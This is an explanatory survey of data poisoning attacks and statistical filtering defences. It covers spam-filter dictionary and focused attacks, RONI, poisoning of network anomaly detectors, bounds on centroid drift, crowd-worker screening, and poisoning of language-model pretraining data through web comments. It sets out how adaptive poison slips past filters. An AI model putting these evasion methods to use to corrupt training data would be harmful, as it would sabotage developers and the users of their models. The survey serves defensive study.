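# Statistical filtering of poisoned training data and how attackers adapt to it

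## Poisoned training data and the idea of filtering it

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to a machine-learning model's training set, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model makes errors it would not otherwise make. Data sanitisation, or filtering, is a common defence that needs few resources. The defender scores every example for how unusual it looks, drops the most unusual ones and trains on the rest. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025), summarising official guidance for its clients, listed data sanitisation and anomaly detection among the measures that government agencies recommend organisations take against poisoning.

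### How a classifier learns, and from whom

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, as a spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. Nobody writes its rules by hand. The developer collects examples, each of them a pair (x, y), where x is a list of numbers describing the input (which words an email contains, for instance) and y is the label, the correct answer. A training algorithm then searches a family of possible rules for the one that fits the examples best. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual procedure like this:

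f* = the rule f that minimises Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The loss ℓ penalises the rule for each example it handles badly, and Σ adds up these penalties over the whole training set. The last term penalises complicated rules to keep the model from just memorising its examples, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

An outsider who contributes an example therefore adds a term to that sum. The algorithm weighs the new term like all the others because the formula doesn't include who supplied it. The procedure also relies on what Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption, that the training examples and the model's later inputs come from the same distribution. An attacker who controls some of the training data can easily violate this assumption.

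Conventional computer security separates a system from the outside world. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) pointed out that machine learning takes its most critical input, the training data, from outside, and that an attacker may need only a user account to poison a system that trains on user data. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, after less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam classifier. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe both cases in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, and note that these attacks were possible because both systems kept updating on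 new input after release.

Models that learn from scraped web pages take in text from unvetted people. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies warn that developers cannot assume such collections are free of malicious content. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate the exposure by simulating what happens to comments that an attacker posts on public pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. Of the comments they inserted there, 71.9% survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those got past the usual filters for language and quality. Multiplied together, these rates give an attacker about a 0.13% chance per page of getting a comment through. That is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents (0.067%) in Dolma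 3, the open training corpus whose filters they used.

### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first separates causative attacks, such as poisoning, which influence the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave the training data unchanged and look for inputs that the trained model already gets wrong. The second axis is the kind of error the attack causes. Integrity attacks get harmful inputs past the classifier, while availability attacks make it block legitimate ones. The third axis runs from targeted attacks on one input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs.

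In their example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer plans to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends innocuous mail with the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so if it trains on the second as legitimate mail, it will tend to pass the first. In a causative availability attack, the spammer instead fills obvious spam with ordinary words until the filter starts to block ordinary mail.

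More recent work usually distinguishes three goals. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, defines indiscriminate poisoning as an attempt to raise the model's errors in general, and targeted poisoning as an attempt to make it misclassify specific inputs. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples carry a pattern, called the trigger, and a label chosen by the attacker, and the model learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. The 2010 taxonomy has no separate entry for backdoors because the first such attack dates from 2017. Vassilev and colleagues also use "availability poisoning" for any indiscriminate loss of performance, whereas in 2010 availability attacks usually meant attacks that caused false alarms.

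The attacker's goal determines how visible the damage is to the defender. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy, so ordinary monitoring will usually reveal it, though perhaps only after deployment. A targeted attack can leave average accuracy unchanged, and Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against. A backdoor requires the attacker to control some training examples and also some inputs at the time of use, which must contain the trigger.

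The weakest useful attacker can only add examples. Steinhardt and colleagues assume this kind of attacker because systems constantly collect new reviews, feedback and insurance claims, whereas changing a stored record would first require breaking into the system. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks on language models, similarly limits the attacker to adding a small number of examples, with no control over the model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. Other attackers can flip labels without changing the inputs, or alter existing examples. Often, though, the attacker cannot choose the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware samples, but antivirus software decides whether the file counts as malicious. The attacker must then use clean-label poison, meaning examples whose labels look correct to a human reviewer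 but whose input content does the harm. Attackers who control the training code or the weights are out of scope, because inspecting the examples cannot stop someone who can edit the model directly.

Attacks range from black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, to white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the filter. Most work on filtering assumes something close to a white-box attack. Steinhardt and colleagues concede that this may seem generous to the attacker, but defend it with a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Determined attackers can often reconstruct the design, and sometimes they don't need to. Graf and colleagues give their attacker no access to the training data, code or weights, but the attacker can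 run the filtering tools that developers have released to the public, and so test a poisoned comment before posting it.

Testing a filter against an attacker who knows how it operates also gives better evidence that it works. The number of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a filter that stops every attack in a test may still fail against the next one. If it holds up against such an informed attacker, the defender doesn't have to guess how much real attackers know. Barreno and colleagues therefore prefer to err on the side of overestimating the attacker.

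The assumption can make a useful filter look worthless, because real attackers are often unsophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages in which the researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 inputs that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods of the research literature. The case is only indirect evidence about poisoning, since these attackers were deceiving a model that had already been trained. It still suggests that a defence against unsophisticated attackers is worth having, provided nobody relies on it to stop more capable ones.

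The last element is the budget ε, the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, so an attacker can add up to εn poisoned examples to n clean ones. Some authors instead define ε as the poisoned share of the whole training set, which is nearly the same when the budget is small. Researchers differ widely on what budget is realistic. Cinà and colleagues count anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount of poison, while Graf and colleagues trained language models on text of which as little as 0.001% was poisoned. A claim that an attack beats a filter therefore means little unless it gives the ε at which the attack succeeds.

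### Four steps and two errors

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, give the general form of a filter. In outline, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the filter's statistics to the training set, for example the average position of each class.
2. Score each example by how far it departs from them.
3. Drop every example whose score lies above a threshold.
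4. Train the model on what remains.

Filters differ mainly in the first two steps. One filter may measure an example's distance from the class average, while another measures its distance from its nearest neighbours. Defenders often set the threshold as a quota, for example by dropping the most unusual 5% of each class. A filter's feasible set is all the examples that would pass it, including ones nobody has written yet.

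Filtering rests on the idea that poison closely resembling clean data should not change the model much, so an attacker who wants an effect must put the poison somewhere unusual, where the filter will find it. Filtering is also convenient because it can leave the learner unchanged. Cinà and colleagues count six families of defence, including ones that change the training algorithm or inspect the finished model.

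A filter can make two kinds of error, keeping poisoned examples and removing clean ones. Lowering the threshold for removal reduces the first and increases the second. A filter with a fixed quota of 5% removes 5% of the training set even if none of it is poisoned. It tends to remove rare but genuine examples, because they also look unusual, and a model that never sees them will handle such cases badly. The tradeoff gets worse as poison gets rarer. If one example in 100,000 is poisoned, a 5% quota removes at least 4,999 clean examples and may still miss the poisoned one.

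The first step is also circular, because in practice the defender has to compute the statistics from data that may contain poison. This makes the filter data-dependent and lets the attacker try to shift the feasible set itself. Theorists compare such filters with an oracle filter, which knows the true statistics of the clean data. Nobody can build an oracle filter, but defenders have good reason to worry if poison can defeat even that.

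How well a filter works depends on whether the attacker has taken it into account. A crude attack ignores the filter, while an adaptive attack searches the filter's feasible set for the most harmful poison. Much of the early literature on poisoning studied crude attacks, limited only by a budget or by the requirement that poisoned inputs be possible ones (word counts, for instance, must be whole numbers). Koh and colleagues tried several published crude attacks against five filters, and none got through. They then designed attacks to pass the same filters, and those succeeded. A defender who had run only the first tests would have wrongly concluded that the filters were secure.

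### A filter on a number line

The difference shows up even when each example is a single number. Suppose there are 97 clean values, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the "model" is just the average of its training data. An attacker adds three poisons, a budget of ε = 3/97, or about 3.1%. The defender's filter drops the five values farthest from the average of all 100.

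A crude attacker puts the three poisons at 50, which raises the average from 0 to 150/100 = 1.5. The filter measures distances from this corrupted average, but it still removes all three poisons, because they lie 48.5 away and the farthest clean value is only about 4 away. To fill its quota, the filter also removes the two lowest clean values, typically near −2.5 and −2.1, since these lie farthest from 1.5. The average of the remaining 95 values is about 0.05, an error that comes entirely from the loss of clean data.

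An adaptive attacker puts the poisons at 1.9, which makes the average of all 100 values 5.7/100, or about 0.06. In a typical sample, about six clean values lie farther from that average than the poisons do, so the filter usually removes five clean values and leaves the poisons in. If the poisons were at 2.5, only one or two clean values would lie farther out, and the five values removed would include poisons. The attack at 1.9 moves the average by only about 0.06, roughly one twenty-sixth of the shift the crude attack would cause without a filter.

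The filter can therefore protect the average without catching any poisoned points. It limits how far out a surviving poisoned point can lie, and three points out of 100 at a modest distance cannot move the average very far. In settings less favorable to the defender than this example, poison that passes the filter may still do serious harm. Real inputs have many features, and small shifts in each may add up. A flexible model, unlike an average, can change its answer on one chosen input and keep all its other answers. An attacker who can add more poisoned points could also shift the filter's own statistics towards them.

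## Spam filters and network sensors, 2004 to 2010

Email filters were among the first learning systems that outsiders had an everyday reason to corrupt. The Bayesian spam filter, the usual type in the early 2000s, counts how often each word occurs in a user's spam and legitimate mail (known as ham). It uses these counts to estimate how strongly each word points to spam, then combines the estimates for the words in a new message. In *So Far, So Good*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) reported a filtering rate of over 99.7%. He thought spammers could get past such a filter only by adding more innocent words or using fewer incriminating ones.

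In two demonstrations at MIT in 2004, John Graham-Cumming, of the spam filter project POPFile, tried to get spam past a filter by adding words to it. In the first, he padded a short spam message with random words, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. In the second, he also put a web bug in each message, a remote image that shows the sender whether the message has arrived, and used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter on which words had worked. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message past that user's filter. Graham-Cumming (2006) notes in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that blocking remote images stops the attack.

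People called all such tricks "Bayesian poisoning", but the 2004 demonstrations were mostly exploratory attacks in the sense of Barreno and colleagues, because the attackers searched for words that the filter already associated with legitimate mail. Stern, Mason and Shepherd corrupted the training itself that year by adding common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. The filter's precision, the share of messages filed as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming instead flooded a filter with spam messages of one made-up word each, to dilute the evidence against every other spam word. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

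A few months later, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) described an attack that took much less effort in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, so they took a spam that the filter had caught and added the word "one" to it 1,000 times. The word was nearly neutral, with a probability of 0.536 for ham and 0.464 for spam. But each occurrence multiplied the odds in favour of ham by about 1.15, and 1,000 occurrences multiplied them by about 10⁶². This outweighed POPFile's original odds of roughly 5,800 to 1 in favour of spam, and the filter let the message through.

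The user poisoned the filter by correcting its mistake, because marking the message as spam added 1,000 to the spam count of an everyday word. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spams stuffed with "thanks", "next" and "end" and corrected POPFile's error each time. They found that it then filed a polite, legitimate email containing those words as spam. They proposed limiting how many times a word can count within one message, which would remove the effect of repetition.

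### Attacking SpamBayes

SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, had no such weakness because it counted only how many messages contained a word. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that an attacker could still make it unusable. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, gives the arithmetic behind the attack. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw score of the word is

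P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

If the training set is half spam, this is simply the share of the messages containing w that are spam. SpamBayes then smooths the score, so that one or two sightings of a rare word do not count for too much:

q(w) = (s·b + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word w, b is the score of a word that appears in none of them, and s sets how much evidence it takes to move a word's score away from b.

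To judge a new message, SpamBayes picks up to 150 words whose scores lie farthest from 0.5 and ignores those between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence. With n selected words, it computes

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln q(w))

where F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. H is close to 1 when the words point strongly to spam. A second number, S, comes from the same formula with 1 − q(w) in place of q(w), and is close to 1 when they point to ham. The message score is (1 + H − S)/2. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

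Nelson and colleagues assumed a weak attacker, who could write the body of an email but not its headers. They also assumed that the victim would always label the email as spam when retraining the filter. The emails are therefore clean-label poison, and careful labelling does not protect against them.

Suppose a training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the word "geologist" occurs in 5 of the spam and 20 of the ham. Its raw score is 0.20. If the attacker sends 101 spam messages that contain it, the word occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.84. A common word that occurs in 500 spam and 2,000 ham messages also starts at 0.20, but the same 101 messages raise it only to 0.23. The attack therefore works mainly by raising the scores of less common words, and an ordinary email contains enough of them to shift its score toward spam.

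An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word in the attack messages, because raising one word's spam score almost never lowers a message's score, and adding a word does not weaken the attack's effect on the other words. The practical version is the dictionary attack, in which each message contains an entire word list. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet newsgroups. They tested both on a public collection of 92,189 emails built around mail from the company Enron. With the Usenet list, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1% of the training set.

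Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, repeated the experiment and got 37% for the Usenet list and 18% for the dictionary, which lacks slang and common misspellings. A hypothetical attack with every possible word reached 96%. He argued that at any of these rates, most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter.

The 1% counts messages, which understates how much text the attack adds. At a 2% share, the Usenet messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire clean training set. A rule against very long messages would catch them. Justin Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, suggested limiting the number of words that the filter learns from any one message. Nelson objected that an attacker could split the dictionary over more messages. An attacker could, but would need many more of them. Fewer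 than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection were longer than 5,000 words (although its creators had removed many attachments). Under a 5,000-word limit, covering 90,000 words takes 18 messages instead of one, so 101 copies of the list would take about 1,800 messages. For a training set of 10,000, that raises the attacker's share from 1% to 18%, which doesn't rule out the attack but makes it much harder to carry out and easier to notice.

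The focused attack doesn't need such bulk, because the attacker wants to block only one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and can guess some of what it will say. The attack emails contain the names of the competitor, its products and its employees, along with other words likely to appear in the bid. After training on these emails, SpamBayes treats those words as signs of spam. In Nelson's tests, an attacker who knew half of the words in the target message and controlled 1% of the training set got the message classified as spam or unsure over 90% of the time. The victim's other mail may be unaffected, so the victim has little reason to suspect an attack.

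### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a defence that scores a message by its effect on the filter rather than by how unusual it looks. The defender trains a small classifier on a sample of trusted mail, trains it again with the candidate message added, and tests both versions on messages with known labels. If the version trained with the candidate makes substantially more errors, the defender leaves the candidate out of the training set.

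The first test averaged results over five pairs of sets, each with 20 training messages and 50 validation messages. Adding any dictionary attack message to the training sample reduced the number of ham messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages caused an average drop of more than 4.4, so a threshold between the two numbers caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. The small samples make the effect easier to see, because one message can change a classifier much more when it is among 21 than among 10,000. They also make the measurement noisy, as the drop of 4.4 from a harmless message suggests.

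Nelson's larger test in 2010 used three pairs of training and validation sets, with 100 messages in each set. He set the threshold by measuring how much known good messages changed the accuracy, and rejected any candidate whose effect was more than three standard deviations below their median. RONI again removed every dictionary message, most by a wide margin. With 1% poison from the Usenet list in an inbox of about 1,000 messages, SpamBayes correctly classified only 47% of ham before RONI was applied and 95% afterwards.

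This time RONI also made mistakes on clean mail, rejecting 2.8% of ham and 3.1% of spam. With no attack under way, it lowered the share of ham that SpamBayes classified correctly from about 98% to 95% but raised the share for spam from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. RONI also takes considerable computation. With three samples, each tried with and without the candidate, the defender trains six small classifiers for every message tested. Nelson also warned that RONI may slow down learning, since a new kind of spam can seem harmful when the filter has been trained only on older kinds. The test also requires a stock of trusted, correctly labelled mail to begin with.

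RONI mostly failed against the focused attack. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. In the second case, the filter classified no target messages as ham without RONI, and only 21% with it. RONI can only measure damage to the messages in its validation sets, but the focused attack damages one future email, which the defender does not know in advance and which may resemble none of those messages.

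A second defence from the 2008 paper adjusted the thresholds for "spam" and "ham" instead of changing the training set, on the theory that a dictionary attack raises all scores but keeps their order. It stopped SpamBayes from filing ham as spam, but it also made the filter mark almost all spam as unsure, even when poison made up just 1% of the training set.

### Letting many small models vote

The problem is harder for network sensors because nobody labels their training data. An anomaly sensor learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If its training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns to accept that attack. Millions of packets are too many to clean by hand.

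In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed cleaning such data by a vote in *Casting out Demons*. They assumed that any particular attack appears only for a short time, while normal traffic recurs. The procedure cuts a long recording into slices of a few hours and trains a separate "micro-model" on each. Every micro-model then labels each packet in a second stretch of traffic as normal (0) or abnormal (1). The packet's score is either the plain average of these labels or an average that gives more weight to models trained on more packets. The defender drops every packet whose score exceeds a threshold V and trains the final sensor on the rest. A micro-model whose slice contained the attack will wrongly label the attack normal, but the other micro-models outvote it.

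Cretu and colleagues tested the method on 500 hours of traffic from three web hosts. They built 100 micro-models from three-hour slices of the first 300 hours, used the next 100 hours as the data to clean, and tested on the last 100. The sensor Anagram, which looks for unfamiliar short sequences of bytes, detected none of the attacks when trained on the raw traffic. After the vote it detected all of them, with false-alarm rates between 0.10% and 0.34%. Even the lower rate meant several hundred false alarms on the busiest host, where 99 of some 775,000 packets were attacks. The researchers planned to sort out the false alarms automatically by sending all suspicious packets to a slower, heavily monitored copy of the server.

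A second sensor, Payl, improved less. Its detection rate rose from 0% to 77% on one host, from 40% to 61% on another and from 64% to 87% on the third. Its false alarm rate also rose on the first two, to 6.6% and 10.4%. Cleaner training data cannot help Payl detect attacks whose mix of bytes resembles ordinary traffic.

An attacker can also defeat the vote by being persistent. If a share p of the micro-models has learned an attack as normal, the attack's packets get a score of about 1 − p, and they stay in the training data if that score is V or below. With V at 0.35, the attacker must reach 65% of the slices. This takes very few packets if they are spread over time, because the vote accepts traffic that recurs in enough slices. Cretu and colleagues inserted one known attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final model, and Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between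 29% and 38%.

Their remedy used models of abnormal traffic shared by other sites that had caught the attack. The poisoned site cleaned its data again with these models, and detection returned to 100%. Comparing the models directly took under half a minute but raised false alarms to about double or more, because traffic that is normal at one site may be abnormal at another. Rechecking the traffic itself avoided the extra false alarms and took between 11 and 33 minutes. The scheme fails if the attacker poisons all the sites together, and a dishonest participant could use it to erase legitimate traffic from its partners' models. Methods that split the training data and take a vote reappeared from 2020 in a different form, with a proven guarantee.

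### Poisoning a traffic detector slowly

The vote requires the defender to have a long recording. Many detectors instead retrain every week on the latest traffic, which gives a patient attacker another opportunity. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that monitored Abilene, a backbone network with 12 nodes in the United States, for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic.

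The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Each measurement is a list of the traffic volumes on all the network's links. These volumes tend to rise and fall together, so four directions describe most of the normal variation. The detector removes the part of each new measurement that these directions account for and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

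An attacker who plans to flood one route can first send fluctuating extra traffic, called chaff, along it while the detector is learning. The chaff increases the variance there, which turns PCA's main directions towards the route and makes the later flood look like normal variation. In the more effective of two versions, the attacker sends more chaff when traffic on the route is already above average. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data and 24% when chaff had increased traffic on the poisoned links by an average of 10%.

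A defender who retrains a detector each week might first remove whatever the previous week's detector flags. Rubinstein and colleagues designed the "Boiling Frog" attack to exploit this filter's dependence on earlier training data. In the first week the attacker adds so little chaff that most of it passes. The next detector is trained on that chaff and tolerates slightly more, so the attacker can add more the following week. When the attacker increased the chaff by 5% per week, the attack had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

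Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) responded with ANTIDOTE, which changes how the detector fits its model. PCA measures spread by variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. ANTIDOTE looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their median. For the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation is 1.4 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the 2 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 40 but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold using a distribution that allows for more large remainders than the bell curve usually used with PCA.

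According to Nelson's thesis, moderate amounts of chaff brought the PCA detector close to random guessing, while ANTIDOTE's performance fell far less and it rejected more of the poisoned traffic. On clean traffic from this network, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as PCA. Unlike RONI, it needed no trusted sample of clean traffic, but it relied on most of the data being clean.

### How far an attacker can drag a centre

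These experiments did not show how much poison an attacker needs in principle. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, answered this for a very simple detector that was popular in network security. The detector keeps the average of its training points, the centroid, and accepts any new point within a fixed distance r of it. An attacker who wants it to accept a harmful point outside this ball feeds it acceptable points that pull the centroid towards the harmful one. The best strategy is to place each poisoned point on the edge of the current ball, on the side facing the harmful point.

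How quickly this works depends on what the detector forgets. Suppose it starts with n points and never discards any. The first poisoned point moves the centre by about r/n, but each later one counts for less, because the average then includes more points. After i poisoned points the centre has moved by at most

D = ln(1 + i/n)

measured in units of r. To move it by three radii, the attacker needs about 19n points, and for ten radii about 22,000n. An earlier analysis by Nelson and Joseph had found the same exponential growth, which is reassuring for the defender. But a detector that never forgets also cannot keep up with honest changes in traffic.

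If the detector instead keeps a fixed window of n points, and each new point replaces an old one or an equal share of all of them, the displacement becomes D = i/n, so moving the centre three radii takes only 3n points. Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the old point nearest to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data. In simulations, the centre still moved at a steady rate, which increased with the number of features in the data. On real web traffic, an attacker with full control of the incoming training data needed to overwrite at most 35% of the initial points to get an exploit accepted.

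The picture changes again if honest traffic keeps arriving. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new points. Each poisoned point pulls the centre forward by r/n, while each honest point, on average, pulls it back by D·r/n towards where it started. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

D = ν/(1 − ν)

however long the attack lasts. The right-hand side is simply the poison budget ε. An attacker with a budget of 5% can thus drag the centre by 5% of the radius and no farther. Patience does not help here as it helped the Boiling Frog attacker, who increased the dose every week.

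Kloft and Laskov applied this result to 20 real exploits against web servers. These lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the ball, so an attacker would have to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For one exploit the formula gave a critical share of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Even the lower shares would require a great deal of traffic on a busy site. The guarantee assumes that the detector keeps accepting all the honest points as the centre moves. If it starts to reject those on the far side, the honest points pull the centre back less strongly, so Kloft and Laskov suggested monitoring the false-alarm rate.

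### Attacks on mail filters outside the laboratory

There is little evidence that spammers used these methods at the time. Mason, a co-author of the 2004 study on common words, wrote in April 2008 that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since, but he thought RONI might be worth implementing. Nelson's thesis reproduces four emails that his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, which consist of strings of words with no sales pitch. Three of them are full of rare words such as "asphyxiate" and "bladderwort", much like pieces of a dictionary attack. Nelson considered the emails possible attempts at poisoning but noted that too few arrived to affect a large provider such as Gmail.

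In 2018, Google's Elie Bursztein described mass attempts to mislead the company's spam filter by falsely reporting spam as "not spam". Nelson and colleagues had assumed that the victim always trains on the attacker's emails as spam, which puts the attacker at a disadvantage. False reports break that assumption. Nelson and colleagues had also tested a "pseudospam" attack that drops it. The attack emails combine the headers of a spam campaign with the text of harmless messages, and the user mistakes them for legitimate mail. When these emails made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes let through or marked as unsure more than 80% of the campaign's later spam, compared with about 10% before. A spammer who controls the reporting accounts can supply the wrong labels directly, without having to fool a user.

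## Screening crowd workers, from repeated labels to AI respondents

Developers often get labelled data through crowdsourcing. They split the job into small tasks, such as naming what a photograph shows, and pay strangers a little for each one through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), about 25,000 MTurk workers produced the roughly 14 million labels of ImageNet, an image collection that drove much of the progress in computer vision. Language model developers also pay crowds to rate answers, which gives attackers a way to poison those models too.

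A worker may make honest mistakes, click at random to finish sooner, or give wrong answers on purpose, and it is rarely possible to tell which from a single label. Requesters therefore tend to filter workers rather than labels. They compare many of a worker's answers with some standard and drop or discount the workers who do worst.

### Repeated labels and weighted votes

The simplest check is to have several workers label the same item and take the majority answer. If workers answer a yes/no question independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time with three workers and 94% with five. This works because independent mistakes partly cancel out, but the requester has to pay for three or five labels per item instead of one.

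Majority voting counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. If the requester knows that a worker is right with probability p, the best weight for that worker's vote on a yes/no question is the log-odds:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. If the first answers "yes" and two of the second kind answer "no", "yes" wins by 2.2 to 0.8. The first worker's answer multiplies the odds of "yes" by 9, and each of the other two answers divides them by 1.5. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the final odds are 9/2.25, or 4 to 1, for "yes".

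A worker who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. One who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.2, so the requester can reverse that worker's answers and learn as much from them as from an expert's. An attacker who lies on every question is therefore harmless if the requester knows the attacker's error rate.

Usually the requester knows neither the error rates nor the true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both from the answers alone. Their model gives each worker m a confusion matrix A, whose entry A(j, k) is the probability that the worker answers j when the truth is k. The procedure runs as follows:

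1. Take the majority answers as provisional labels.
2. Estimate each worker's confusion matrix by comparing the worker's answers with the provisional labels.
3. Use these matrices to work out how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

In step 3, the most probable label is the k that maximises

ln d(k) + Σ ln A(answer of worker m, k)

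where d(k) is the estimated share of items in class k, and the sum runs over the workers who labelled the item. For a yes/no question with two equally common answers and workers who err equally often on both, this is the log-odds vote. The formula may add up the workers' evidence only because the model assumes that their errors are independent once the true label is given.

With K possible labels, each confusion matrix has K² entries, so the method needs enough answers to estimate all those error rates. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) compared majority voting, the Dawid-Skene model, and GLAD, a related model that also estimates how hard each question is, on four real datasets. In one dataset, 164 workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. With only two labels collected per question, majority voting got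 76.9% of the answers right and the Dawid-Skene model 75.7%. With eight labels per question, the Dawid-Skene model got 92.5% right and majority voting 89.6%.

Two of the four datasets contained real spammers, who had answered many yes/no questions with about 50% accuracy. Ueda and colleagues added simulated spammers, who answered every question at random, until they supplied half of all labels. On the two datasets with real spammers, majority voting became clearly less accurate as the number of simulated spammers grew. The Dawid-Skene model and GLAD stayed robust on all four datasets because both estimate each worker's ability and so give little weight to random guesses.

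### Known answers, agreement scores and label errors

A more direct check is to mix in "gold" questions, whose answers the requester already knows. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of the platform Figure Eight. A new worker first answers ten gold questions. After that, each page contains nine real tasks and one gold question, and the worker must maintain at least 70% accuracy on the gold questions.

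Ten gold questions separate careful from careless workers only roughly. If they are yes/no questions and the pass mark is seven, someone who guesses at random passes 17% of the time, while a worker with a true accuracy of 80% fails 12% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, the two error rates are about 6% and 9%. More questions would reduce both, but experts have to write them, and the requester pays workers to answer them without learning anything new about the data. Requesters can also tell workers immediately whether they answered a gold question correctly. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports that giving workers such tests both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality better than doing either alone.

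Opinion questions have no right answers, but surveys can include trap questions to which almost nobody could truthfully answer "yes". The Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) used four of them in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 American adults. 6% of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. 18% said "yes" to at least one trap question. After these respondents were removed, the share who said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 other questions fell from 7% to 1%. The tendency to pick whichever answer comes first, another sign of carelessness, fell only from 7 percentage points to 3 on average, so the traps probably missed some careless respondents.

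Mercer also tested a filter that made the data worse. It kept only respondents whose name and address matched a national file of registered voters, which removed 64% of the sample and raised the share who said "yes" to almost everything to 12%. About half of all respondents had declined to give their contact details. Only 3% of this group said "yes" to almost everything, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details, so the filter had removed mostly honest people who valued their privacy.

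Even a filter that removes the right people can move an estimate away from the truth. Before screening, the survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% in the 2024 presidential election, close to Trump's actual win of 50% to 48%. Once Mercer removed everyone who fell for a trap, Harris led by three points. Harris voters were apparently overrepresented among the honest respondents, and the bogus respondents had masked this because they tended to say they had voted for the winner.

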